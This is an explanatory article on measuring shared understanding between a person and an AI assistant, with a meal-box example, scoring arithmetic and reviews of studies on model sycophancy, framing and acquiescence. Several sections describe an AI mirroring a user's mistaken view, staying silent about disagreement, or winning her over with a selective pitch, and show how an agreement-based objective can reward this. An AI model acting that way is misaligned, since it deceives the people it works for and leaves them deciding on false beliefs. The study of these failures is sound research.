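# Measuring shared understanding between a person and an AI without rewarding agreement

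## What shared understanding is, and why agreement is a poor measure of it

A person and an AI system share understanding when each can tell what the other believes, and why, on the matters their joint work depends on. They need not believe the same things. Two colleagues may understand each other well while arguing about a plan, or agree on it without understanding each other. Developers of AI assistants have practical reasons to measure shared understanding, because a person who knows what an assistant thinks, and on what grounds, can better judge when to rely on it, and an assistant with an accurate picture of the person's view can address the point on which they differ. The easiest measures to build count how often the two sides agree, but an assistant can raise that count by repeating the person's opinions.

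Here, an AI's "beliefs" are the answers and probabilities it gives when someone asks it a question. Nothing below depends on whether they are more than that.

### The manager and the assistant

Suppose a company delivers meal boxes to 20,000 subscribers. For years, about 3% of them cancelled each month. In March the company raised the price of a weekly box from $40 to $44. It also switched to a cheaper courier that month, and late deliveries rose from 5% to 15% of boxes. Cancellations then rose to 5% a month, or 1,000 people instead of 600. The manager thinks the higher price is driving subscribers away, but the AI assistant that helps her with the company's data attributes the cancellations to late deliveries. She has the budget to undo only one of the changes.

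Suppose a colleague separately asks the manager and the assistant for the main cause of the extra cancellations. The manager puts 70% on the price, 20% on late deliveries and 10% on something else. The assistant puts 25% on the price, 65% on late deliveries and 10% on something else. An item is any single question that both can answer. Each side's *own view* is what it believes about an item before it learns what the other believes. This item is a *disagreement item* because the two own views differ.

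*Agreement* means that the person and the AI hold the same view on an item. *Understanding* means that one side correctly says what the other believes, or would say, on that item. Either can occur without the other, so there are four combinations:

- They disagree and understand each other. The manager blames the price, and she can report that the assistant blames the courier because late boxes tripled in March. The assistant can report that she blames the price because the complaints reaching her desk are about the bill.
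- They disagree and do not understand each other. The manager takes it for granted that the assistant, having seen the same spreadsheet, also blames the price. The assistant's picture of her is equally wrong: it has her down as undecided.
- They agree and understand each other. After reading the exit surveys together, both blame late deliveries, and each can say which answers persuaded the other.
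- They agree and do not understand each other. The assistant has gone through the exit surveys alone overnight and now blames the price too. The manager, who has not asked it again, still thinks it blames the courier, while the assistant wrongly supposes that its earlier arguments had won her over.

An agreement score can't distinguish pairs who understand each other from pairs who don't, because it gives the same mark to all pairs who agree and the same mark to all pairs who disagree. Even a correct description of the other's view may not show understanding. A manager who assumes that everybody thinks as she does will describe the assistant's view correctly whenever they agree, without having learned anything about it. Psychologists call this assumed similarity, or *projection*. Removing it from a score takes some arithmetic, which comes later.

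Understanding is *shared* when the person and the AI each understand the other, but it can also be one-sided. An assistant with access to a year of the manager's emails may predict her opinions very well while she has no idea what it would say.

### Shared mental models

Research on human teams has an older term for something close to shared understanding, the "shared mental model". A mental model is a person's internal picture of how and why something happens, and it is shared when several people hold it in common. According to Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, the main finding about human teams is that people with similar mental models of their task and of each other can accurately predict what their teammates will need and do. They add that few empirical studies had tried to quantify shared mental models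 in teams that include a machine, partly because it is hard to say what the AI's mental model is.

The word "shared" covers two different things in that finding. Similar models of the *task* are a kind of agreement, which the manager and the assistant have if both think late boxes cause cancellations. An accurate model of *each other* is understanding. People in a well-drilled human team tend to develop both, because training together leads them to see the job alike and get to know one another, so a researcher may lose little by measuring one instead of the other. This is much less safe with an AI assistant, because it can adopt a person's account of the task in a single reply, without having trained with them or having any reason to think the account is true.

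### An objective with a distance in it

A research agenda called collaborative causal sensemaking starts from the observation that, in high-stakes settings, an expert working with an AI does not yet reliably do better than the best individual working alone. The agenda attributes this to developers training AI systems to hand over answers, whereas experts reach decisions by piecing together a causal story, noticing what they are unsure of and adjusting their goals as they go. An AI partner would have to take part in that work, which means keeping track of the person's picture of the situation as well as its own. To test whether it does, one could compare the person's and the AI's forecasts, their answers to what-if questions (*counterfactuals*), or their *causal graphs*, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. It is still an open question how to make these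 comparisons without simply rewarding the AI for agreeing with the person.

At the centre of the agenda is a schematic objective, a quantity that training would try to make as large as possible. In simple symbols:

$$J = R - \alpha\,D(W_{P}, W_{A}) - \beta\,D(G_{P}, G_{A})$$

$R$ is the task reward, which measures how well the joint work turns out. For the meal-box company, it might be the number of subscribers who stay.

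$W_P$ and $W_A$ are the world models of the person and the AI, meaning their pictures of what causes what, and $D$ is a distance between them. $D$ can be defined in many ways, and a simple one for the meal-box case is to add up the gaps between the two probabilities for each cause and halve the total. The gaps are 45 points on the price, 45 on late deliveries and 0 on something else, so the distance is 45 points, or 0.45. The weight $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty for this distance.

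$G_P$ and $G_A$ are the two sets of goals, and $\beta$ is the weight on the distance between them. Suppose the manager needs revenue this quarter and the assistant is working to keep as many subscribers as possible. They could agree completely about causes and still recommend different things without understanding why.

Penalizing the distance between the two world models makes some sense because the manager and the assistant have to make one decision between them. If they have the same evidence and are still far apart on a matter of fact, at least one of them is badly wrong, and honest discussion ought to bring them closer. But the penalty disappears whenever the distance falls to zero, however that happens. The assistant can copy the manager's 70% on the price, or it can persuade her to accept its own 65% on late deliveries, by fair argument or by a slick and selective pitch.

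The task reward pulls the other way, at least sometimes. Suppose late deliveries really are the cause, and let $R$ be 1 if the manager fixes the courier and 0 if she cuts the price. Leave goals aside. An assistant that copies her earns a reward of 0 and pays no penalty, so $J = 0$. Now let the assistant argue its case honestly, and say this changes her mind three times in ten, with the distance closing when it does and staying at 0.45 when it does not. On average

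$$J = 0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (0 - 0.45\,\alpha) = 0.3 - 0.315\,\alpha$$

Honest argument scores higher than copying only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.95. Above that, the assistant scores higher by telling the manager she was right, even though she is wrong and the company keeps losing subscribers. A misleading pitch that works nine times in ten scores $0.9 - 0.045\,\alpha$, which is higher than honest argument for any value of $\alpha$.

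This version of the problem is easier than the real one, because $R$ measures the true outcome. In a real company, the outcome arrives months later and also reflects the season and competitors' actions. If the developer substitutes a quicker measure, such as the manager's rating of the conversation, the task reward may well reward the copying.

Collaborative causal sensemaking addresses this by proposing that the AI contest the person's view when the evidence is against it. In one of its examples, a teacher tells an assistant just to give a struggling pupil the worksheet. The assistant replies that the worksheet will raise his scores but that his confusion may come back when he gets to momentum, and asks whether to flag the matter for review. That is sensible, and an assistant that did the same in the meal-box case would show the manager the courier figures before she cut the price. But this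 behaviour comes from an additional rule about how the assistant should act. The formula's three terms don't enforce it, and for some weights, as the arithmetic shows, the formula discourages it. The agenda reports no experiment and lists formalisation and measurement among the remaining challenges, so it is fairest to read the objective as a sketch of what matters.

### When the right amount of agreement is 60%

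Laboratory studies have the same problem when they measure shared understanding by agreement. Srivastava and colleagues asked online volunteers to play the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decide whether to land a probe. For each of ten landings, the volunteers made a decision and then saw the recommendation of a computer program. They believed the program was an intelligent adviser, but the researchers had scripted its answers. The researchers counted how often the volunteer's decision matched the program's recommendation and used the count as what they call a "crude measure" of shared situation awareness, a term for teammates' common grasp of the information their goals require.

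In the first phase, with 90 volunteers, the program was always right. Volunteers who had seen no background information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry matched the program about 60% to 85% of the time, and those who had seen this information matched it about 80% to 95% of the time. The higher rate does not by itself show better shared understanding, because matching a program that is never wrong is the same as being right. The researchers point out that the design conflates the two.

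So the researchers ran a second phase with another 90 volunteers and a program that was right only 60% of the time. It failed under particular weather conditions that nobody had told the volunteers about. A volunteer with a perfect score on the agreement measure would have been wrong 40% of the time. The researchers say the ideal was for volunteers to agree with the program 60% of the time.

Even 60% agreement would prove little. If the program judges six of ten landings correctly, a volunteer who judges all ten correctly agrees with it six times. A volunteer who agrees with all four of its mistakes and only two of its correct judgments also agrees with it six times, but is right about only two landings.

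Across all the landings, background information had no statistically significant effect on how often volunteers ended up agreeing with the program. It did have a significant effect on the landings where the program was wrong. Volunteers who knew more about the conditions accepted fewer of the program's mistakes, though they still accepted roughly 40% of them. Finding this effect required a record of the right answers. Even with that record, the agreement count doesn't measure understanding in the sense used here, because it compares the volunteer's own decision with the program's and leaves out what the volunteer *expected* the program to recommend. The program couldn't have understood the volunteer either, because it was scripted and had no representation of the volunteer.

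### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the cost of accuracy. The form that most damages a measure of shared understanding is *mirroring*, which means adopting or repeating the other side's stated view without a reason to think it true. In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters someone to get something from them, but AI researchers mostly use the term for a pattern in a system's outputs, regardless of motive. They trace this pattern largely to training on human approval.

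Researchers agree less than one might expect about what counts as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours described by whether the AI defers to the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through subtler means such as tone and omission. Open agreement with a user's checkable mistake appears in 44 of the papers, and letting such a mistake pass without comment appears in 11. Of the 106 experts they also surveyed, 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but the experts differed a good deal over which behaviours count. This disagreement affects results. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark of whether models give way when a user disputes a fact, but as the least sycophantic on a benchmark of how models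 handle requests for personal advice.

Tacit agreement matters as much as open agreement when measuring shared understanding. If an assistant answers the manager's question about discounts and never mentions the courier, it has told her nothing false, but she will reasonably conclude that it shares her view.

Among the definitions that Ye and colleagues collect, one by Atwell and co-workers is especially helpful because it applies when nobody knows the right answer yet. On this definition, an AI is sycophantic to the extent that it moves towards the user's stated position *further than the evidence warrants*, compared with a reasoner who updates by Bayes' rule. Some movement is legitimate, because the manager talks to customers and her opinion is therefore evidence. Suppose she is twice as likely to blame the price when it is the cause as when it isn't. The assistant should then double the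 weight it gives to the price, from 25 to 50, leave late deliveries at 65 and something else at 10, and rescale so that the total is 100%. That gives 40% for the price, 52% for late deliveries and 8% for something else. Moving to 40% on the price takes proper account of her opinion, so an assistant that adopts her own figure of 70% has gone 30 points too far.

The weakness of this definition is that somebody has to choose the "twice as likely" figure, which sets how much the manager's opinion is worth as evidence, and a different figure gives a different verdict on the same assistant. Still, the definition rules out the crude remedy of rewarding the AI for disagreeing, because an assistant that stayed at 25% whatever she told it would also be ignoring evidence.

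### What a score might track

A score might also track whether the manager's and the assistant's beliefs about the world are true, and her decision ultimately depends on this. Truth is independent of how much they agree and how well they understand each other. They could agree that the price is to blame, explain each other's reasons flawlessly, and both be wrong because a rival had started offering a free month.

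Suppose again that late deliveries are the true cause. The table compares four ways the conversation between the manager and the assistant might end.

| How the conversation ends | Do they agree? | Does each understand the other? | Who is right about the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant adopts the manager's view and tells her so | Yes | Yes, on what the other believes | Neither |
| The assistant keeps its view but tells her she is right | No, though it looks as if they do | Only the assistant understands | The assistant |
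| The assistant wins her over with a selective pitch | Yes | She knows what it believes but has a distorted idea of why | Both |
| They argue, neither moves, and each can state the other's case | No | Yes | The assistant |

A score based on what the two sides say at the end of the conversation would rank the last of these pairs lowest. But the manager in that pair knows exactly what she is betting against if she cuts the price, and which delivery figures to watch afterwards.

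The three quantities also differ in how hard they are to measure, which partly explains why agreement is so popular. The company can compute agreement right away from answers it already has. To measure understanding, it also has to ask each side what the other would say and check the reply against the other's own view. To learn the truth, it might have to go back to the old courier in half its districts, keep the new one in the rest, and wait a few months to see who cancels.

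## Recording each side's views before they talk

To check whether the manager knows what the assistant believes, the company needs a record of the assistant's beliefs from before she could influence them. It needs the same record of hers. A colleague who takes no part in the conversation can collect both in six steps:

1. Choose the scope. Write down the decision, the causes that bear on it and the goals at stake, and ask about nothing else. Otherwise matters that make no difference to the decision will fill up the score.
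2. Write the items and set some aside at random as *held-out items*, which the two sides will not discuss. Nobody can answer these by remembering the conversation.
3. Ask each side privately for its own view on the remaining items. Once the assistant has read the manager's opinion, nobody can tell its view from an echo of hers.
4. Ask each side privately to guess the other's answers. Some guesses will be right before the two have exchanged a word, and without this baseline the conversation would get the credit for them.
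5. Let them talk.
6. Ask both sides for their own views and their guesses on the held-out items, and strike out any item that came up in the conversation after all.

The scope can be quite small. *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* (Jain and Khurana, 2026) suggests "local alignment", which means attending only to the entities, mechanisms and goals active in the joint task. For the meal-box company, these are the possible causes of the extra cancellations and the choice between revenue this quarter and keeping subscribers. The manager's opinions on remote work are left out, even if an assistant with access to her emails could predict them well. The colleague may leave out the true cause because nobody has thought of it, so "something else" should always be a possible answer, with room to say what.

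### Choosing the items

Each item needs a fixed set of answers or a probability, so that the colleague can compare the two sides. Many items should be ones the two sides disagree on, because where they agree, either side can predict the other's answer correctly just by assuming the other shares its view.

One disagreement can supply many items if the colleague works out what each account implies in a new situation. Suppose 2,000 subscribers joined under an offer that holds their price at $40 until September, but their boxes arrive late as often as anyone's. If the price is to blame, about 3% of them should have cancelled in April, as in earlier years. If late deliveries are to blame, close to 5% should have. "Did more than 4% of them cancel in April?" is then a good held-out item, as long as nobody has split the April figures by offer.

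The items should also vary in difficulty. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built AI simulations of 1,052 American adults and tested how well each predicted that person's answers to 150 survey questions. Guessing the sample's most common answer for everybody was right 59.3% of the time. Simulations based only on demographics scored 60.4%, so demographics added almost nothing about the individual. A guesser can get easy items like many of these right by knowing about people in general. But if every item is so hard that all guesses are near chance, the score can't separate good guessers from bad ones either.

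The colleague should also drop any question the manager has already answered. If she wrote "it's the price" in an email last week, an assistant with access to her inbox can look the answer up. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with their interviews, but still found that the interviews contained the answer to about one scored item in ten. For about four in ten, the interviews contained evidence from which the simulation could infer the answer. A measure of understanding should reward that kind of inference.

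### How steady the manager's answers are

Park and colleagues asked people the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and the two answers matched 79.5% of the time. This inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict a person's answers, and repeating a question gives a rough estimate of that limit.

But the limit is somewhat higher than the repeat rate. Suppose the manager would blame the price 80% of the time and late deliveries 20% of the time if asked on many different days. Two of her answers would match $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time, but an assistant that always guessed "the price" would be right 80% of the time.

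The same holds for correlations. If a measurement has reliability $r$ (its correlation with a repeat of itself), even a perfect predictor can reach a correlation of at most $\sqrt{r}$ with it. On questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues report a repeat correlation of 0.76, so the maximum is about 0.87. Their best-informed simulations, which used both interviews and surveys, reached 0.64. A standard correction, which divides by the square root of the product of the participants' and simulations' reliabilities, raises this to 0.74. Part of the simulations' apparent error therefore came from the participants' own inconsistency.

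The colleague should ask the manager a few of the items again some days after the first round but before the talk. After the talk, a different answer may just mean that she has changed her mind.

People may give an answer without having an opinion. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public would evaluate policy issues that did not exist. Offering "I have no view" as an answer removes many such responses. The colleague can also include one invented cause, such as a new packaging supplier. If the manager confidently gives it 15%, her other percentages deserve less weight.

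Asking people questions can change how they later behave. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) pooled 116 tests in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* and found that asking people to state their intentions or predict their own behaviour shifted what they later did by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A later review limited to health, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, gives smaller effects of 0.14 of a standard deviation for students and 0.05 for everyone else.

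Those figures are about behaviour, and asking for *reasons* may have a larger effect on beliefs. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil had people rate how well they understood things like zippers, write out step by step how they work, and rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower. *Too humble for words* describes a related hypothesis, that explaining a policy in this way makes people's attitudes to it less extreme. So a manager who has to write out how a $4 increase leads someone to cancel may become less sure of it before the assistant has said anything. It is safer to ask for her probability first, then a one-line reason. With enough managers, the colleague can also skip the first round for a random subset and see whether their later answers differ.

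### Asking the assistant

An AI model's *context* is the text it is given as input when it answers. When the model gives its own view, its context should contain the company's data and the item, but nothing that reveals the manager's opinion.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people, about 90 queries each. They then had five models give personal advice with and without this history, and counted how often the models avoided telling the user they had done wrong. Adding a profile that summarised the user raised the rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. The colleague can't know in advance whether this assistant is affected, and starting a fresh context takes almost no effort. Any memory feature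 should be off too, because *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that carrying notes between sessions may increase sycophancy.

When the assistant guesses about the manager, however, it should have whatever it normally knows about her, so the colleague asks for that guess in a separate context.

After the talk, the colleague asks the assistant for its own view on each held-out item twice, once in the same conversation and once in a fresh context that includes any new evidence the manager brought but not her opinions. If the two answers differ, the assistant may have given reasonable weight to her judgment, or it may have mirrored her. The colleague should check the manager's guesses about the assistant's views against the fresh-context answers, because she can very easily predict what the assistant will say in the conversation if it is repeating her opinions.

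One answer isn't enough to record a model's view, because models give different answers to the same question. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered each question about healthcare decisions ten times. A typical configuration gave its most common answer between 63% and 84% of the time, depending on the question. Eliciting a model's view through free conversation is no more consistent. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), two runs of the same set-up reached the same verdict on the model's opinion 79.1% of the time.

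Wording matters more, at least when it is slanted. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models each answered two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem, 20 times per version. They chose one particular option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), all seven models in the main analysis moved towards the political assumption built into a question. *FramingQA* (2026) reports similar shifts towards a user's implied stance in law, medicine and finance.

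Plain rewording seems to have much less effect. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five frontier models each gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases, though ten pairs is a small test.

The colleague should write several neutral versions of each item. "How much damage has the price rise done?" is slanted because it assumes the manager's view that the rise did damage. The manager should get the neutral wording too, because wording can also affect people's answers. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), the wording of a statement shifted people's initial beliefs on two topics, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs.

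### What an AI's own view can be

If an assistant's answers move with the wording, one might doubt that it has a view to record. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this doubt into a test. They put 16 different prompts to nine models about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, a party game with hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Then they supposed that a single hidden number $z$, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision,

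$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})} = a + b\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $a$ and $b$ may differ from prompt to prompt. Together they fix how high the belief must be before "yes" becomes the likelier answer, and $b$ sets how sharply the answer then changes.

If a model has nothing like a belief, estimating $z$ from some of its answers should not help to predict the others. It helped a great deal for the most capable models, where the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models did much worse. Their answers still rose and fell with $z$, but the level of belief at which they switched to "yes" depended on whether the prompt described a bet, a cost or a threshold.

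On this evidence, an assistant's own view is whatever stays stable across neutral questions, and a single answer measures it with some error. The measurement can be good for the best models, where one stated probability kept over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that stated confidence changes with the format of the question and isn't a stable property of the model. These results may be compatible, since Smolin and Wilder also found single probabilities a much poorer guide to weak models.

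Framing can also affect well-known models. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), describing the same odds as gains instead of losses changed the category of the model's advice in 14.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 56.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Because the effect varies this much between models, the colleague has to test the assistant the company uses.

Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about a case several times, and took several probabilities from each chain of reasoning. About half of the variation in those probabilities came from differences between the chains. Each sample should therefore use a new chain of reasoning, because repeating the question at the end of the same one makes the assistant's answers look more consistent than they are.

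Running each of three neutral wordings 20 times, starting fresh each time, gives 60 answers. The record should show their average as the assistant's own view, along with their range. If the favoured cause changes between neutral wordings, the entry should be "no settled view", as it would be for the manager.

### Yes-or-no questions, and "you" or "she"

People tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether AI models do the same. He gave five models, all now old, nine tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question came in five phrasings. The neutral one offered two named options, such as whether a clause was "valid" or "void". Another asked whether the clause was valid, and the other three asked whether the model agreed, didn't agree or disagreed,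 respectively, that it was valid.

The models did not lean towards agreeing. In English, replacing the named options with a plain yes-or-no question raised the number of answers rejecting the statement by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", even where "no" signals agreement.

His counts for the "disagree" phrasing seem to fit a different reading better, that the models lean towards rejecting whatever statement they are given. GPT-4o chose the first option, such as "valid", 2,129 times out of 3,394 under the neutral phrasing. If it had been consistent, it would have said "no" 2,129 times when asked whether it *disagreed* with that option, but it did so only 1,476 times. The other four models also said "no" less often than consistency required. On either reading, "Is the price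 to blame, yes or no?" is a bad question, because it may push the assistant's recorded view away from the manager's for reasons unrelated to the company. It is better to name all the causes and rotate their order.

The grammatical person also matters, and this affects the assistant's guesses about the manager. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that change their minds. They assembled 3,016 pairs of replies. The two replies in each pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models judged each reply separately in two ways. In the first person, the model played the poster and said whether the reply had changed "its" view. In the third person, it predicted whether the reply had changed the poster's view.

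All eight models reported fewer changes of mind as a third-person observer than when playing the author. The difference was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. As the author, it accepted a reply that had failed in 37.6% of all judgments and rejected one that had succeeded in 8.0%. As an observer, it made these errors in 8.6% and 38.2% of judgments. Its total error rate hardly changed (45.6% and 46.8%) and was close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model gives way more readily when it faces an argument directly, which is another reason to record each side's views outside the conversation.

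If the colleague tells the assistant "You are the manager" in the first round and asks "What would she say?" in the second, a change in its guesses may come from the different wording alone. The third person is better for both rounds, because the manager also answers about the assistant in the third person.

### One complete record

The record might look like this for two disagreement items, one from before the talk and one held-out item from after it.

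| Entry | Manager | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence seen | Company spreadsheet, customer complaints | Company spreadsheet |
| **Before the talk: what was the main cause of the extra cancellations?** | | |
| Own view | Price 70%, late deliveries 20%, something else 10% | Price 25%, late deliveries 65%, something else 10% |
| Reason given | The complaints are about the bill | Late boxes tripled in March |
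| Steadiness | Four days later: price 60%, late deliveries 30%, something else 10% | 60 fresh runs: late deliveries 50% to 75%; averages for the three wordings 61%, 65% and 69% |
| Guess of the other's view | Price 65%, late deliveries 25%, something else 10% | Price 45%, late deliveries 45%, something else 10% |
| **After the talk, held out: did more than 4% of the fixed-price subscribers cancel in April?** | | |
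| Own view | 30% likely | 70% likely in a fresh context, 60% in the conversation |
| Reason given | Their bill hasn't changed | Their boxes are late too |
| Guess of the other's view | 65% likely | 35% likely |
| Did the item come up in the talk? | No | No |

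## Separating understanding from agreement in the score

The colleague's record has four entries for every item: the manager's own view, the assistant's own view, and each side's guess of the other's view. Scoring the share of correct guesses would reward projection (assuming the other side shares one's own view), because the manager and the assistant agree about most things. Looking separately at the items on which their own views differ fixes most of this problem. For probabilities, a regression serves the same purpose.

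### The coorientation model

Communication researchers have been comparing these four entries for half a century. Eveland and Hutchens (2012), in *The Political Coorientation of Young Adults in Voluntary Associations*, trace the idea to the psychologist Theodore Newcomb. In 1953 he described two people who both hold a view of the same object and who talk partly to find out where the other stands. Jack McLeod and Steven Chaffee made this into a measurement scheme in the early 1970s, the *coorientation model*, which has three kinds of comparison:

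- Agreement compares the two own views. There is one such comparison for each pair.
- *Congruency* compares a side's own view with its guess of the other's view, so there is one for each side.
- *Accuracy* compares a side's guess with the other's real view. Again there is one for each side.

So far, "understanding" has meant accuracy. Congruency is how much one side *thinks* it agrees with the other. Brown (1976) points out in *Causal Analysis of Coorientation Variables Using a Non-Experimental, Longitudinal Design* that congruency describes one person, while agreement and accuracy describe the pair, and neither member has to be aware of them.

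The psychiatrist R. D. Laing and two co-workers had made similar comparisons between husbands and wives in 1966, and went a level further, to what each spouse thought the other thought he or she believed. The vocabulary varies across this literature, which can complicate searches. *Glossary* (Kenny, 2024) sets out a revised version of Laing's scheme in which congruency is called "assumed agreement" and knowing what another person believes about some object is called "empathy". "Understanding" in that version means seeing a person as that person sees himself or herself.

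Two items from the meal-box record show how the comparisons relate. Before the talk, the manager blamed the price and guessed that the assistant did too. She was congruent because her guess matched her own view, but the two sides disagreed, so her guess was wrong. On the held-out question about the fixed-price subscribers, she thought it unlikely that more than 4% of them had cancelled in April, and guessed that the assistant thought it likely. The two sides disagreed again, but this time she was not congruent and her guess was right.

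There is a general rule here for yes-or-no items. Write $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no. Let $x$ be the manager's own view, $y$ the assistant's own view and $g$ her guess of $y$. Then $xy$ is $+1$ if they agree and $-1$ if they don't, $xg$ does the same for congruency, and $yg$ for accuracy. Since $x^2 = 1$,

$$(xy)(xg) = yg$$

So her guess is right exactly when agreement and congruency match, meaning that she expects the assistant to agree and it does, or she expects it to disagree and it does. Brown warns that the three measures are statistically dependent because they share components. On yes-or-no items, any two of them determine the third. If a study reports that people who think they agree with their partners are also more accurate, the reason may only be that most partners agree.

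### Ten claims, seven of them agreed

Every yes-or-no guess about the other side's answer is therefore also a guess about whether the two sides agree on that item. Suppose the colleague asks about ten held-out claims, and the manager and the assistant agree on seven. Here is how four possible assistants would do at guessing the manager's answers.

| Assistant | Right on the 7 agreed items | Right on the 3 disagreement items | Right on all ten | Average of the two groups |
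|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses its own view | 7 | 0 | 70% | 50% |
| Knows they agree on 70% of items, but guesses at random which | 4.9 on average | 0.9 on average | 58% | 50% |
| Always guesses the opposite of its own view | 0 | 3 | 30% | 50% |
| Understands her fairly well | 6 | 2 | 80% | 76% |

On the raw score, the assistant that understands the manager is one item ahead of the assistant that only projects. If we instead average the accuracy on the two groups, the three disagreement items count as much as the seven agreed ones, and the gap widens to 76% against 50%.

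The assistant in the second row knows something true about the manager, namely how often she agrees with it, and the raw score punishes it for using that knowledge. It guesses "same as me" on 70% of items, chosen at random, and "the opposite" on the rest. It is right about 70% of the items they agree on and 30% of the others, which comes to

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

More generally, suppose the two sides agree on a share $p$ of items, and the assistant guesses "same as me" on a share $q$ of items without knowing which ones they differ on. Its expected raw score is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. When $p$ is above one half, this is largest at $q = 1$, so the assistant does best by assuming that the manager always agrees with it.

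The average of the accuracies on the two groups doesn't have this flaw. The same assistant is right on a share $q$ of the agreed items and $1-q$ of the disagreement items, and these average to 50% whatever $q$ is. An assistant can score above 50% only if its guesses carry some information about which items the two sides differ on.

Accuracy on the disagreement items is the most informative single figure, and reporting it alone would be simpler. The score also includes agreed items to catch an assistant that always guesses the opposite of what it believes, since that assistant would get every disagreement item right.

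People are much better at guessing another person's view when they share it. McLeod and Chaffee complained in 1973 that accuracy seldom exceeds chance, or what people would achieve by projecting, that is, assuming the other person agrees with them. Eveland and Hutchens review later work, including a study by Huckfeldt and Sprague of voters in South Bend, Indiana, and the people they knew. Respondents were right about the other person's choice of candidate about 90% of the time when the two had the same preference, and about 60% of the time when they didn't. Pure projection would have given 100% and 0%, so these voters knew something about each other. But their raw score depends heavily on whom they know. At those two rates, someone who agrees with nine in ten acquaintances will be right 87% of the time, and someone who agrees with half of them will be right 75% of the time, though both are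 equally good at recognising a disagreement.

Eveland and Hutchens' own data came from 25 student groups just after the 2008 American presidential election. Members said which candidate each of the others had supported, and those who talked more often were more accurate. This relationship depended strongly on how alike the group's preferences were, probably because the accuracy score contains so much agreement, although talk itself may also work differently in a divided group.

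In their study, Eveland and Hutchens coded "I can't tell" as inaccurate. This seems harsh for a measure of an AI, because an assistant loses nothing by guessing if admitting ignorance counts as a mistake. The colleague could record the share of such answers separately for agreed and disagreement items, or ask for probabilities, which let the assistant express its doubt (scoring them comes later).

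### Knowing people in general

Averaging the two groups removes the reward for projection, but an assistant can still score above 50% without knowing anything about this manager. Managers who have just raised a price and are reading complaints about the bill may tend to blame the price. If they do, an assistant that knows this will predict many of her answers correctly, including some on which it disagrees with her.

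Lee Cronbach identified this problem and several others in the 1950s. At the time, psychologists measured "empathy" by having two people fill in a personality questionnaire and then asking one to fill it in again as the other would. They measured how closely the guesses matched the real answers and correlated the result with things like leadership. In a 1954 technical report, *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (followed by a much-cited article in 1955), Cronbach objected that this number mixes several unrelated things, so researchers risk giving psychological interpretations to mathematical artifacts. For example, other researchers had found correlations between "empathy" and "projection", but the two scores share components, so they would be correlated even if everybody had answered at random.

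His remedy splits the error of a guess into four parts. It requires one judge to guess several people's responses to several items. For example, the assistant might guess what both the manager and the company's head of operations would say to two claims.

| Claim | Manager's real view | Head of operations' real view | Assistant's guess for each of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A price cut would bring cancellations below 4% | 80% | 40% | 65% |
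| Going back to the old courier would do so | 40% | 60% | 55% |

The assistant has given the same pair of answers for both people. Its errors divide up like this:

- *Elevation* is the error in the overall level. The guesses average 60% and the real views 55%, so the error is 5 points.
- *Differential elevation* is the error in how high each person's answers run compared with everybody's. The manager's real answers average 60% and the head of operations' 50%, but the guesses average 60% for both. After removing the overall error, the assistant is 5 points off for each.
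- *Stereotype accuracy* concerns the typical answer to each item. Averaged over the two people, the price cut really does come out 10 points above the courier, and the guesses have the same gap, so the error is 0.
- *Differential accuracy* concerns what is left, which is how a particular person departs from the pattern on a particular item. The manager leans 15 points further towards the price cut than the averages would suggest, and the head of operations leans 15 points the other way. The assistant misses all of this, so its error is 15 points.

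Squaring and adding gives $25 + 25 + 0 + 225 = 275$, which is also the average squared error of the four guesses. This assistant knows the typical person perfectly but has no idea who blames what, and a single accuracy score would rate it as middling.

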